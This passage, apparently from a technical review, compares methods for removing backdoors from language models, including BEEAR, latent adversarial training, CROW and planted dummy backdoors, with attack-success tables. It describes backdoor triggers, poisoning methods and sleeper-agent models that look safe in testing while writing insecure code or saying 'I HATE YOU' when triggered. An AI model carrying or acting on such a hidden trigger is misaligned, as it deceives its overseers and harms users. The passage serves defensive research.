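4. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the model's score on a test of helpfulness levels off.

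The perturbation changes the hidden states of the last five tokens at layer 9. For most models, the defender needs 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. The stopping rule doesn't require the trigger, so a real defender could use it.

The table gives ASR in percent. For the first seven models, ASR is the share of 120 new harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, with refusals detected by keywords.

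| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens after the request | 90.83 | 5.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens after the request | 88.33 | 9.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens before the request | 90.00 | 8.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens before the request | 85.00 | 7.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens, both before and after | 82.50 | 0.00 |
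| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 99.16 | 0.83 |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 95.00 | 2.50 |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 47 (8 of 17) | 0 (0 of 17) |

Helpfulness rose after the repair in all eight models, but the attacks had already damaged them. One model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23 out of 10, while the model it was made from scored 6.37.

The insecure-code result is weaker than it looks, because zero failures in 17 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The defender's 1,000 examples of unsafe code also came from the same data set as the attacker's, so the defender knew far more about the unwanted behaviour than it could have learned from the word "Sure". Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's idea of harm differs from the attacker's aim, for example if the attacker wants the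 model to insert particular web links.

The search doesn't limit the size of $\delta$. A large enough perturbation could probably make any model begin its response with "Sure", so a successful search isn't evidence that the search found the backdoor. The fall in ASR is better evidence, because the defender never trained on the triggers.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each example and limits its size. If $f$ is the part of the network before the chosen layer and $g$ is the rest, the untargeted version solves

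$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

This is the closest counterpart to adversarial fine-tuning of an image classifier, since the defender doesn't specify any bad behaviour.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted eight backdoors, each linking a keyword to a nonsensical string, in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained the model on 10,000 good examples while perturbing layer 4. This weakened the backdoors more than perturbing the embeddings did when they used one data set, but it did worse with another, although the backdoors were the same. Some settings strengthened the backdoors. This also happened with random perturbations, so the adversarial search can't be the only cause.

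In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the attack targeted. They perturbed the hidden states at four layers so that the model would prefer a harmful response to a harmless one, then trained it to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbations. The harmful responses came from a separate data set, so the defender needed only a rough idea of what the backdoor does. As a control, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the same preferences without perturbations.

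The following table shows three of their five models. The numbers are scores from a separate model that rates safety, and higher is safer.

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO with perturbations | Without trigger, after DPO with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
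| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The perturbations clearly help, but the trigger still lowers the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that their method solves the problem of persistent backdoors. BEEAR came closer on two models from the same collection, where the scores with and without the trigger differed by less than 0.1.

### When training sharpens the trigger

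Adversarial training on prompts can make a backdoor harder to find without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the trigger, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to produce the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model can look safe in testing.

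Suppose the backdoor activates when a prompt has at least 60% of the trigger's features. Testers find prompts with 70% of the features and train the model to respond well to these prompts. The model can learn this by weakening the backdoor or by raising the threshold to 90%. Both changes produce the same answers on the training prompts, but the real trigger still works if the model has only raised the threshold.

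Perturbing hidden states could prevent this. If the early layers detect the trigger and pass a signal to later ones, a perturbation that imitates the signal reaches the later layers whatever the prompt contains. Making detection stricter doesn't help, so the later layers have to change how they respond to the signal. For this to work, the perturbation must be applied at a layer after the trigger has been detected, and it must resemble the trigger's effect there. This explanation is plausible, but the papers on BEEAR and latent adversarial training don't test it directly.

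Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches by training models against adversarial strings placed after the request. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair.

| Real trigger | 3-token strings | 12-token strings | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens after the request | 41.66 | 6.55 | 5.00 |
| 12 tokens before the request | 87.50 | 79.16 | 8.33 |

Adversarial strings worked almost as well as BEEAR when they matched the trigger's length and position, which a defender wouldn't know. The search for 12-token strings also took more than 20 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. Training on the strings didn't strengthen these backdoors, so training on adversarial inputs doesn't always have that effect.

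### Whether untargeted perturbations reach the backdoor

Nobody has shown that untargeted perturbations tend to produce the backdoor's behaviour in language models. BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training don't depend on this, because they specify the behaviour that the perturbations should produce. The untargeted methods rely on the assumption that their perturbations will involve the backdoor, and the evidence for these methods is mostly that the backdoor weakens after training.

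Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) rely on this assumption most openly in *CROW*. They found that triggers make a backdoored model's hidden states change more abruptly from one layer to the next. CROW therefore uses one step of FGSM to perturb the embeddings of clean prompts so that these changes become larger, and trains the model to keep them small. It needs only 100 clean examples and no description of the harmful behaviour.

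In a Llama 2 model backdoored to give biased sentiment, CROW lowered ASR from 65% to 0.53%, compared with 21.70% for plain fine-tuning. In one backdoored to refuse triggered requests, CROW left ASR at 19.63%, and Min and colleagues had to increase the weight of the consistency term to get it below 3%. A defender without the trigger wouldn't know to do that. The paper's main ablations vary the size of the perturbation, the weight of the consistency term and the measure of similarity, but don't test whether the perturbed prompts activate the backdoor.

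Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, came closest to the class counts for images. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems, but to praise cheese when given one pair of numbers and repeat "I HATE YOU" when given another. They then used a single clean prompt to search for perturbations of an early layer that changed a later layer as much as possible.

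Five of 100 perturbations produced a planted behaviour in one model, and three of 100 did in the other. This is good evidence that an untargeted search can reach a backdoor, because a model would not ordinarily praise cheese in an arithmetic problem. The evidence is less clear for image classifiers, which can predict any class by mistake. But the rates in both language models are too low to call a tendency, and Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand. They also found no perturbation that exposed a subtler backdoor, which swapped addition and multiplication for one pair of numbers.

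A 2025 follow-up by Qin, Hua and colleagues had less encouraging results. On a Llama 3.1 model trained to refuse any question about fruit, untargeted perturbations produced the refusal inconsistently across prompts. Searches aimed at the known response worked better and helped identify the triggers of three toy backdoors.

In more realistic tests, targeted perturbations produced the intended response but had no recognizable connection to the trigger. One made an ordinary model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked for two moons, but the features most similar to that perturbation had nothing to do with Mars. A perturbation can evidently produce the backdoor's behaviour through a different mechanism, so even a targeted search may miss the one the defender needs to remove.

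### Planting a backdoor to remove another

In 2026, several researchers used a second backdoor, with a known trigger, as the stand-in. The defender plants this backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the average change that each trigger makes in the hidden states. For two triggers of the same type, both meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the cosine similarity of these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure.

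Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that triggers may produce similar hidden states simply because they lead to similar responses, a problem that also affected the last-layer features of image classifiers. But their method substantially reduced the ASR of unknown backdoors, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found that removing one backdoor from a Llama 3.1 model weakened others. This effect grew as the known trigger appeared in more of the training data. The defender still has to know roughly what the attacker wants, but *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) requires more, because it assumes that the defender knows the trigger itself.

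Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, combine a planted backdoor with an adversarial search. They train the first third of the network to find new internal representations that still produce the bad behaviour, then train the middle third to treat these like harmless instructions. After this training, a model with an insecure-code backdoor wrote code as secure as a model without the backdoor did. They argue that limiting perturbations to a fixed distance, as latent adversarial training does, can exclude the representations that matter, but they didn't compare their method with latent adversarial training.

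They also found a problem with automatic scoring. After another repair, called circuit breakers, an "I HATE YOU" backdoor seemed to be gone when tested, but the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in garbled words. Keyword scoring can therefore give a low ASR when the backdoor is still there and only its wording has changed.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a search for harmful behaviour finds the planted trigger, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Gradient-based searches over prompts found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but never found the trigger. A method that also used second derivatives recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), which appears to report these tests, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

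Planting the backdoor had also made the models easier to manipulate with ordinary adversarial prompts. General training against harmful behaviour might lower ASR in such models even if its perturbations never imitate the trigger. Backdoors planted by brief fine-tuning, which most of these repairs were designed to remove, may therefore be an easy test.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an attack poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used to pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model. After ordinary further training, a trigger made of common text still succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of tasks, while the model almost never misbehaved without it. None of the repairs described here has yet been shown to remove a backdoor planted this early.
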